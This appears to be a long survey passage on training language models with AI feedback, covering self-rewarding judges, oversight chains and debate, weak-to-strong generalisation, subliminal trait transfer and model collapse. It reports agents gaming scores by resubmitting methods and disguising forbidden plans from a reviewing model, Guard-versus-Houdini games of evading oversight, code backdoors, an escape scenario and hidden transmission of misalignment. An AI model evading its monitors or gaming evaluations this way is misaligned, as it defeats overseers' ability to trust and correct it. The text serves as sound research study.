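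In each round, the model writes four replies to a new prompt and scores each one three times. The replies with the highest and lowest averages form a training pair. The method for learning from these pairs, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), doesn't need a separate preference model. For a prompt x with preferred reply y⁺ and rejected reply y⁻, it minimises

−log σ(β · log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β · log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]),

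where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference copy, and β controls how far the model may move away from that copy. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred reply and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63.

The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the evaluator, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% after the seed training to 15.38% after the first round and 20.44% after the second. Its judgements also agreed more closely with human rankings. The model improved on most kinds of request, but not on mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

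Two other models contributed to the main experiments. Llama 2-Chat, whose developers had used more than a million human annotations, wrote the new prompts. Claude 2 compared successive versions of the model on 253 validation prompts, which helped the researchers decide when to stop training. Llama 2-Chat is replaceable, because Yuan and colleagues found that the model in training could write the prompts itself.

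They expected the improvement to level off eventually. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found a reason when they ran the method for four rounds on Llama3.1-8B. As the model improved, its worst replies improved too. By GPT-4o-mini's scores, the gap between preferred and rejected replies shrank to a ninth of its original size. The DPO update is proportional to

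∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x),

the difference between the weight changes that would make each reply more likely. As the model's internal representations of the two replies converge, this difference approaches zero and the training signal disappears.

The researchers' remedy is to take the preferred and rejected replies from different versions of the model. They use the initial model's worst reply as the rejected one if it scores lower than the current model's worst. To find better preferred replies, they briefly train a temporary successor and use its best reply if it scores higher than the current model's best. With about the same computation, this method reached a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding. The method keeps the training signal strong, but it cannot correct a mistaken idea of quality because the current model still does the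 scoring. The seed data again included human judgements, in 1,871 judging examples where GPT-4o's ordering matched human ratings.

Other variants try to improve the judge or have it assess smaller pieces of work. In Meta-Rewarding, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, the model also judges its own judgements and learns from the result. The argument for this step is that feedback from a judge that never improves stops being useful and invites reward hacking. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the judge to individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers, after seed training on examples of both judging and reasoning. In both methods, the verdicts still come from the model being trained.

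### Two attempts at open-ended training from "zero data"

*G-Zero* uses no judge. A Proposer model writes a request and a hint on how to answer it well, and a Generator model answers the request once without the hint and once with it. Training then treats the answer written with the hint as the better one. The human-written prompt for the Proposer gives the example of a request for a resignation email, with a hint to thank the manager for specific experiences rather than in general terms.

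The Proposer's reward depends on how much the hint changes the Generator's view of its unassisted answer a₁, …, a_T to the request q:

δ = (1/T) Σₜ [log π(aₜ | q, a₍<ₜ₎) − log π(aₜ | q, h, a₍<ₜ₎)],

where h is the hint. If each token had a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.4 with it, δ would be 0.22. A hint that tells the Generator nothing new leaves δ near zero. The full reward subtracts penalties for long hints and repetitive requests.

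δ measures how much a hint changes the answer, but not whether the change is an improvement. A hint to write the email in rhyme would also make the original answer much less likely, so the Proposer would earn a reward for it, and training would teach the Generator to prefer the rhyming version. *G-Zero* reduces this risk by training only on pairs from the lower half of the δ values and by filtering out answers that are repetitive or far longer than the unassisted ones. It has no judge to check that hints improve answers. Instead, it assumes that they usually do, and its mathematical guarantee depends on the hinted answer being better often enough.

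After two rounds, the average score on seven measures of chat, instruction following and mathematics rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval, the Llama model improved from 24.12 to 27.86, while the Qwen model fell from 8.94 to 8.47. The Qwen model's largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, from 7.19 to 12.40, although more than 70% of its training pairs involved advice, writing and other tasks without a checkable answer. *G-Zero* attributes this gain to a transfer of logical depth. The gain might also be similar to the effect of random rewards on earlier Qwen models.

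R-Zero, which relies on a majority vote, scored slightly higher on that AIME test (13.34) but made the Qwen model worse at following instructions. People supplied the Proposer's prompt, its two examples, the filters and the base model's pretraining text. The Llama model had also been instruction-tuned before the loop began.

*J-Zero* trains a judge along with a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger writes requests and gets a higher reward when the judge gives the Solver's answers low scores. The Solver's reward is the judge's score. The judge learns from pairs of answers that are ranked without using its scores. In half of the pairs, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer requests. In the other half, the Challenger splits a request into three to five smaller tasks, the Solver does each one, and the Challenger combines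 the results. This combined answer counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

To check these labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. In the first iteration, Claude agreed with 87.9% of the labels that favoured the Solver over the Challenger, but with only 21.1% of those that favoured the combined answer. Training used equal numbers of each, so Claude agreed with about 55% of the judge's first labels overall. The combined answers first won more than half of their comparisons in the fourth iteration, and later won between 70% and 80%.

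The loop worked despite this poor start because its judge, the existing reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, was already trained. The preference data for that model was curated through "human-AI synergy", according to the title of its paper. "Zero data" therefore means that the loop adds no outside data, although its judge had already depended on some. The following results for Qwen3-4B-Base show how much the judge contributed without further training.

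| Method | Tasks with a check | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero with a judge that keeps learning | 54.38 | 20.81 |

With a fixed judge, J-Zero achieved 82% of the full system's gain on tasks with checkable answers and 60% on open-ended tasks. This version also beat G-Zero and R-Zero, neither of which had a reward model to learn from. Comparing the full system with those two methods therefore mixes the benefit of a judge that keeps learning with the benefit of having a ready-made judge. Comparing it with the fixed-judge version better isolates the benefit of continued learning. The two versions improved at nearly the same pace for three iterations. The fixed judge then stopped helping, while the full system kept improving through the tenth iteration.

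On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, J-Zero's average gain was only about one point. For every method, the researchers stopped training when average benchmark scores began to fall and kept the version from before the decline. The choice of final models therefore depended partly on the human-written answers in some of those benchmarks.

### How training magnifies a judge's faults

A judge can be right most of the time and still have a consistent weakness that training exploits. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, measures how much style misleads a judge by varying how elaborate the better and worse replies are. Before the loop trained it, J-Zero's judge picked the better reply in 97.4% of pairs when that reply was the more elaborate one, but in only 85.1% when it was the plainer one.

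This weakness matters more as a model improves. Suppose 10% of the training pairs set a plain good reply against a polished bad one, and the rest are easy to judge. At the error rates above, 3.8% of the judge's labels are wrong. A stronger model rarely writes a reply that is both poor and badly presented, so the hard pairs make up a larger share. If they reach 90%, the same judge gets 13.7% of the labels wrong.

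Choosing the highest-scoring reply magnifies the effect of the judge's errors. Suppose four replies are equally good and their scores differ only because of these errors. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score is on average about two points above the lowest. Training would then treat this random difference as a difference in quality. Scoring each reply three times, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces such random errors by about 42% if they are independent, but it does not reduce a consistent preference for polish. Errors also account for more of the difference in scores when replies are nearly equal in quality, which is why the shrinking gap that Wang and colleagues measured is harmful.

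Wang and colleagues also repeatedly fine-tuned a model on the replies it had rated highest. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 reached 9.58% in the second round and fell to 6.63% by the fourth. Its replies on AlpacaEval were 12% longer than before the first round, but its replies on Arena-Hard, another set of requests, became 6% shorter, so a growing preference for length can't fully explain the decline.

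A judge may also favour replies that resemble its own. When the same model writes and judges, it may score familiar phrasing too highly, and nothing inside the loop would reveal the error. The rubric can add to this bias, as Yuan and colleagues' does by reserving a point for replies that sound like an AI assistant. Similarly, a judge choosing the reply most like a polite and friendly person's might prefer one that accepts a user's false claim to one that corrects it. RM-Bench's comparison of plain and elaborate replies would not detect this preference, since both replies could be equally elaborate.

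Test scores can hide these faults. Other language models judged J-Zero's open-ended answers, and if they share the training judge's bias toward polished answers, some of the measured gain comes from style. AlpacaEval adjusts for length, but other aspects of style could still raise the scores.

Several remedies work without new human labels. Developers can show the judge both orders of a pair, average over several principles, or divide by length in the training formula, as G-Zero does. J-Zero's judge also became less dependent on style as it learned from pairs made inside the loop. Its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on pairs where the better reply was the plainer one. However, this judge started from a reward model already trained on curated preferences, and the researchers could recognise the improvement only because RM-Bench specifies which reply is better.

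Someone has to notice a fault in a principle before it can be rewritten, but the rewrite doesn't require new labels. Faults that nobody has thought of are harder to find, because a second AI judge may have learned the same preference from similar text, but new human comparisons can reveal them. For that reason, Yuan and colleagues kept 541 judging examples with human rankings out of training, to test whether the model's verdicts still matched people's.

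Human labels can also be flawed. Earlier crowdworkers, for example, preferred evasive replies. When Bai and colleagues decided that they wanted explanations instead, they could not use the old labels to judge whether the new assistant did better, so they asked crowdworkers for new comparisons under new instructions.

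## Chains in which each model supervises the next

Crowdworkers could compare two replies about harmful requests because they could understand both, but they could not do the same for a million lines of unfamiliar code or rival designs for a city's transport system. One way to address this is to use a chain of supervisors. People train a model on work they can judge, that model helps to judge a stronger one, and the stronger one helps to judge the next. Most of the direct human judgement enters at the first link, so the result depends on how much of it the later links preserve.

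### Three designs from 2018

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. A person, H, works with several copies of a model, X. To answer a hard question, H asks X a series of easier subquestions and combines the answers. X then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the improved copies of X help H in the next round. If Amplify(H, X) stands for H and the copies working together, then in each round

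Xₜ₊₁ learns to imitate Amplify(H, Xₜ).

X starts with random weights, so its first answers are useless, and at first it can learn only to answer questions that H can answer alone. Once X can answer those, H can use its answers to handle slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next. A second model learns to imitate H's part of the work, because training needs far more answers than a person could give.

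Suppose a person, H, has to choose between two transport designs. H might ask a model, X, what each would cost, whom it would serve and what could go wrong. H then combines the answers, which takes a value judgement about whether a cheaper network is worth longer waits. No answer key defines a good choice, so the human signal comes from how H divides the question and combines the answers. For the next model to improve on X, H working with several copies of X has to do better than one copy alone. AlphaGo Zero similarly relies on its network playing better with search than without it, but it also gets a signal from the rules of Go, which determine who won.

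In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced H with a hand-written program and used five algorithmic puzzles. In one, X is given a shuffle of 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after the shuffle is repeated many times. The program splits 20 shuffles into two runs of ten. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using only 7,000 calls to the program. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that results from a program written to divide puzzles are not evidence that people can divide real problems.

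*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes recursive reward modelling, in which trained agents help a user evaluate another agent's work. The user's feedback trains the first agent, A₁, through a reward model, as in RLHF. A₁ then helps the user evaluate A₂, and in general Aₖ₋₁ helps with Aₖ. If Aₖ writes a novel, the helper agents might summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters, so the user can judge the book without reading all of it.

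The human signal here is the user's feedback, which covers a smaller share of the evaluation as k grows. For this signal to guide later models, a model must be able to learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and evaluating an outcome must be easier than producing it. The user also has to think of everything worth evaluating. If no helper checks whether the novel copies an existing book, Aₖ's training does not discourage copying.

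*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, in which two agents answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and only the winner earns a reward. Suppose two agents are asked where to go on holiday, and Alice suggests Alaska while Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects to Bali because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The person only has to judge the last point in dispute, rather than survey every destination.

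The design rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For example, suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and Bob thinks she is wrong. She then has to give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob picks that half for her to split again. After about 20 halvings, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

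*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reports that the original debate design assumed the honest side could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. The paper introduces protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit and identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of images, even though that player had to beat all nine possible lies. But the players could not fake pixels, and the judge had been trained on correctly labelled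 digits. Irving and colleagues discuss at length the danger that a human judge who starts with a false belief may reject a sound argument.

### How errors pass along a chain

If each link preserves a judgement with probability 0.95, and errors at different links are independent, then n links preserve it with probability 0.95ⁿ. That is 0.60 for ten links and 0.36 for twenty. For ten links to preserve 95% of judgements, each would have to preserve about 99.5%.

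With yes-or-no judgements, a later error can accidentally undo an earlier one. The last of ten links then agrees with the original judgement in

½ · (1 + 0.9¹⁰) = 67%

of cases. This is little comfort, since the figure approaches 50% as the chain grows, and a coin would do as well.

The assumption that the links fail independently is doubtful. If every link fails on the same 5% of cases, all the losses occur at the first link, and a chain of any length preserves the other 95%. Shared errors therefore accumulate less than independent ones, but they are harder to find because no model's output differs from its predecessor's.

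Shared errors also make some kinds of correction ineffective. Suppose three supervisors vote at each link, and each is right 95% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is wrong in only 0.7% of cases, and ten links preserve 93% of judgements. If all three always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help, and ten links preserve 60%, the same as with one supervisor per link. Three copies of one model are likely to be closer to the second case, and so are different models that learned a misconception from the same web pages.

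Leike and colleagues call it an open question whether errors accumulate, and suggest using ensembles of agents or agents that actively look for mistakes. A check that catches four in five errors would raise the accuracy of each link from 95% to 99%, and that of a chain of ten to about 90%. In the shuffling puzzles and similar ones, the program that stood in for H refused to answer when the subanswers were inconsistent. This catches contradictions but misses wrong answers that are consistent with each other. Answers to questions that needed one more level of division were also slightly less accurate, because each depended on several correct subanswers.

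If a person can still judge the work at a later link, losses accumulate only from that link onward. With an accurate human check halfway along a chain of ten, only the last five links can lose anything, and they preserve 77%. But the chain is used because people can't judge the later work well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which people and a series of agents align each new agent in turn. It argues that the plan can fail even if no agent sabotages it, because the research may look compelling and still contain critical errors that people and agents both miss. It offers no measurement of how often this happens.

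### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI tested a single link with models in both roles. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as a stand-in for human supervisors and a large one as a stand-in for a system that people can't judge. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which gave the ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

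PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. For reward modelling, which means predicting which reply people prefer, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. The reward modelling result is the most discouraging for a chain, because the models in it would have to predict human preferences.

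A student can outdo its supervisor because it doesn't have to learn the task from the labels. Pretraining has already given it a concept of, say, positive sentiment, and the labels only have to indicate that concept, much as a written principle does in Constitutional AI. In one experiment that supports this explanation, a simple classifier trained with correct labels on the large model's internal activations averaged 72% accuracy on several language tasks, while full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the large model on the weaker model's labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, so the flawed labels had made the right concept easier to detect in the activations.

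The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, and when the gap in size was large, their accuracy often peaked and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It warns against training too long on weak labels and derives limits on the student that depend mainly on how well the weak model generalises and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

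Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the error-chain calculation. Burns and colleagues reduced copying further by adding a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Like other methods that reward confidence, this one depends on the student's initial predictions being right, and on some tasks it helped little or did harm.

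They also built a chain of four models, in which each supervised the next larger one. On chess puzzles, this worked better than having the smallest model supervise the larger ones directly, especially for the largest students. The chain produced small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling. Intermediate models help when one big step in size loses a lot of performance and several small steps lose little, which was true only of chess.

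Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their setup may be easier than the real problem. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they might reproduce human errors more faithfully than the students in the experiments reproduced a small model's errors. Second, the students' pretraining text contained human-level work on these tasks, but no text contains superhuman work, so superhuman ability might be harder to draw out. This second difference, which they call pretraining leakage, also affects the question of where the signal came from, because a student that surpasses its supervisor by using concepts from human writing has drawn on a second human source. An image model pretrained without any labels also surpassed its weak supervisor, which partly answers this worry.

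### Scaling laws for nested oversight

The supervised models in those experiments had no reason to resist. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well a chain works when they do. They treat each link as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to evade oversight. Every model has an Elo rating in each role, and the Guard wins with probability

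p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G and E_H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. After a win, the supervised model counts as trustworthy and becomes the next Guard. Every link has to hold, so the chain succeeds with the product of the individual probabilities. This is the error-chain calculation again, except that p now depends on the size of each step.

Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and both roles improve equally with ability. The aim is to oversee a model 400 points more able than the first Guard. Doing this in one step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. The overall success rate falls to 56% with three steps and 52% with four. Without the Guard's advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%, so nesting helps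 only if overseeing is the easier of the two roles.

The researchers then measured the ratings by having language models play Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden enemy, judge debates, search for backdoors in code, and act out a scenario in which an AI tries to escape from a company. They calculated the chance of successfully overseeing a model with a 400-point lead in general ability, assuming the best number of steps. On their scale, people would prefer such a model's replies to the weaker model's about ten times out of eleven.

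| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Escape scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best partly because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability, while debaters became no better at misleading them. With code, attackers gained more from general ability than defenders did, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked.

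These percentages are rough. Engels and colleagues tested only single links of the chain, and they note that dependence between steps could make errors either compound or shrink. They produced the Houdinis by prompting ordinary models, and such Houdinis may be a poor guide to a model that is deceptive without being told to be. Their calculation also assumes that the first Guard is trustworthy, which something outside the chain has to ensure.

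How reliable a chain has to be depends on its use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines an argument that an AI research agent inside an AI company would not sabotage the company's work. The argument depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate implies that it is mostly honest, it stays honest once in use, and it works where some errors are tolerable. The last claim might hold for an agent that runs thousands of separate experiments, but it is harder to defend for one whose mistakes go into the training of its successor.

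### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on preferences, not just judgements. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, a "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on them came to prefer owls too. Simon Willison's blog post *Subliminal Learning* describes the paper's illustration, in which the teacher continues the list 693, 738, 556 with 347 and 982. When asked for its favourite animal, GPT-4.1 answered "Dolphin" before training on such lists and "Owl" afterwards.

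According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga*, the trait passed even when the researchers had filtered out references to it, and it also passed through code. Cloud and colleagues report that misalignment can spread the same way, through data that look harmless. The effect occurred only when teacher and student had the same base model, which suggests that not every model could learn the trait from the numbers.

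A short calculation explains why shared starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ to those weights. For some input, let J be the rates at which the model's output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step that brings the student's output closer, by reducing the squared difference, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying this change by the teacher's own, weight by weight, and adding up gives

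Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖².

Because a square can't be negative, the student's weights move on balance in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the input is about. If the two outputs already agree, the weights don't move. For example, with two weights, let Δ be (0.1, 0.2) and J be (3, −1). Then JΔ is 0.1, and the student moves in proportion to (0.3, −0.1). The second weight moves opposite to the teacher's, but the dot product with Δ is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, which is still positive.

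The result covers one small step towards the teacher's exact outputs. It doesn't determine how far the student will move or whether its behaviour will visibly change. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait, and the argument no longer applies.

Experiments also haven't settled the extent of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it as reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, whose fine-tuning procedure OpenAI doesn't disclose, and as present in two small open models. Even so, students only sometimes inherit the trait. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The calculation above doesn't depend on LoRA, but it is also consistent with full fine-tuning producing an effect too small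 to notice. If LoRA is the cause, developers who update all the weights have less to worry about.

In these experiments a person had usually given the teacher its trait with a short prompt, for instance by telling it that it was obsessed with cats. The student therefore learned a trait that a person had specified, from data in which no reader would have found it. Filtering the content of training data does not fully control what a chain transmits. Loops such as R-Zero use copies of one base model, which is the condition under which the effect occurs.

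### Automated alignment researchers

A model can supervise another more indirectly by designing its training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each group of five agents worked on one fault in a small open model, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) or obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and saw the scores. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours in total.

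For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. For example, shares of 0.4 and 0.1 on two benchmarks give a score of 0.2. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero, so a method can't succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting the others.

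People decided what counted as success. Chen and colleagues chose the ten faults, the three to five benchmarks used to score each one, and the tests used to check that a method did not damage general ability. They also chose a further benchmark for each fault and kept it hidden from the agents. The agents chose the training methods and data, under rules that forbade them to use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's behaviour. In 74% of the methods, the training data included text that the small model itself had generated.

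For all ten faults, the method with the best score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains mostly held up in Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through adversarial conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalise. The agents' search therefore worked partly because humans had chosen several different measures.

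The agents also drew on human research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on an approach from a published paper. Removing the literature review lowered the score on sycophancy from 29.4% to 20.7%, although each figure comes from a single run.

For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake that idea. On three faults, no human idea both preserved general ability and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to overtake the best human idea.

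Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could learn from every failed attempt, and their result is the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck in noisy tests inflates it. They add that researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might have done better. In a separate experiment that avoids some of these problems, they gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 new runs and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well. Since the agents in both groups had read the same human literature, this shows only that they did not need a person to pick the starting point.

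Monitoring found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Others used training data that imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan so that the model reviewing it would not recognize it. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the monitor was also a Claude model, so it may have missed cheating because of blind spots it shares with the agents.

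In an early trial closer to a real chain, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising against the same audit.

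The method also requires that someone has already noticed a fault and built a test for it. Chen and colleagues warn that a stronger model may develop failures that were too rare or too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure, and without a benchmark the agents would have no score to improve.

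## Training on text that models have written

Claude Sonnet 5's best training set for the unfinished Claude Opus 4.8 contained only about 2,400 examples. Developers also pretrain models on hundreds of billions of tokens of model-written text. In pretraining, no reward or judge separates good outputs from bad, so the model learns whatever the text contains, including the mistakes. The training signal therefore comes from wherever the content of the text came from.

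### What seeds synthetic text

A model that receives a short request such as "write a story" thousands of times tends to return similar stories, so developers give it a different seed each time.

In 2022, Yizhong Wang and colleagues introduced Self-Instruct, which started from 175 tasks that people had written. They showed OpenAI's GPT-3 language model eight instructions and had it continue the list. A program discarded new instructions that were worded too much like existing ones, and GPT-3 wrote answers to the rest. They added the new tasks to the pool of examples for later prompts. This produced about 52,000 instructions, and GPT-3 followed instructions much better after fine-tuning on them.

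The 175 tasks showed GPT-3 what a task looks like, but they contained almost none of the content in the 52,000 tasks it wrote. If GPT-3 wrote a question about the capital of Australia, both the question and answer came from its weights, and so from the human text it was pretrained on. The method did not check whether the answers were right.

A web page gives a model more to start from. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), researchers had a model rewrite each document several times as an English Wikipedia article. The originals averaged 1,243 tokens and the rewrites 708, so ten rewrites provide almost six times as much text as the original. The content still comes mainly from the original. If a page gives the wrong year for a battle, all ten rewrites may repeat it. If the page doesn't name the general, the model can add the name only from its own pretraining,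 and may get it wrong.

A model can also turn a document into questions and answers, as SPICE did for reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) includes such text in a large comparison of pretraining data. The model selects which questions to write and takes the answers from the document. A question can also combine two facts, so its answer appears nowhere in the document.

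The survey by Yang and colleagues also covers a more modest use of models, in which they only select which human-written pages to train on. For the dataset FineWeb-Edu, Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated web pages for educational value, and a smaller classifier learned to predict the ratings. Training on the selected pages raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 12%.

### Model collapse in the simplest case

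Suppose one model writes the training text for the next, which writes the training text for the one after that. The simplest version of this loop needs no language at all. Draw n numbers from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The best mean is the sample average x̄, and the best variance is

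v = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

Then draw n new numbers from the fitted distribution, fit again, and repeat. To see what happens to the variance, split the squared distances from the true mean into two parts:

Σ (xᵢ − μ)² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)².

The left side has an expected value of nσ². The average of n numbers has variance σ²/n, so the last term has an expected value of σ². This leaves (n − 1)σ² for the middle term, and therefore

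E[v] = (1 − 1/n) σ².

The fitted variance is too small on average because it is measured from the sample mean, x̄, instead of the true mean. With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation. After 100 generations it is 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰), and after 500 it is less than 1%.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would correct this bias, but it wouldn't prevent collapse. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove that the variance still goes to zero in practically every run, even though its average over all runs stays constant. Suppose a quantity rises or falls by 50% in each round with equal probability. Its average stays the same, but one rise and one fall leave it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its starting value. A few runs grow large enough to keep the average up while most shrink. With 100 samples per generation, the median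 run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations with the correction, and about 13% without it.

The time to collapse grows in proportion to the sample size, so with a million samples per generation the process would take ten thousand times as long as with 100. Larger samples in later generations help even more. If the sample doubles every time, the expected variance after any number of generations is at least

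(1 − 1/100)(1 − 1/200)(1 − 1/400) … ≈ 0.98

of the original. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also finds that samples that grow fast enough can prevent collapse, and that biased estimates speed it up.

When the data are words instead of numbers, the rare ones disappear first. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. If ten rolls include no 2, and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one of the six numbers 73% of the time. Suresh and colleagues show that a word that occurs λ times in the original text survives k generations of such sampling and reweighting with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). Over ten generations, a word that occurs five times has at least a 39% chance of surviving, while one that occurs a hundred times has at least a 99.995% chance.

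### Collapse in a language model

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare events, from late collapse, in which its outputs vary little and barely resemble the original data. The paper adds that real models also make errors unrelated to sample size, because a network may be unable to represent the data exactly and training may not find the best weights.

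They tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the fine-tuned model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They measured perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is.

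In one version, each model trained for five passes through its data, and no original text remained in the training sets after the first generation. Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. In the other, the models trained for ten passes, and every generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text. Performance got only slightly worse. The comparison suggests that keeping a little human text prevents much of the decline, but the number of passes also differed, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

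Average perplexity also understates the damage. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a muddled but relevant paragraph about churches. The ninth-generation model continued the same passage with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models wrote more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. When the researchers penalised repetition, the models did even worse.

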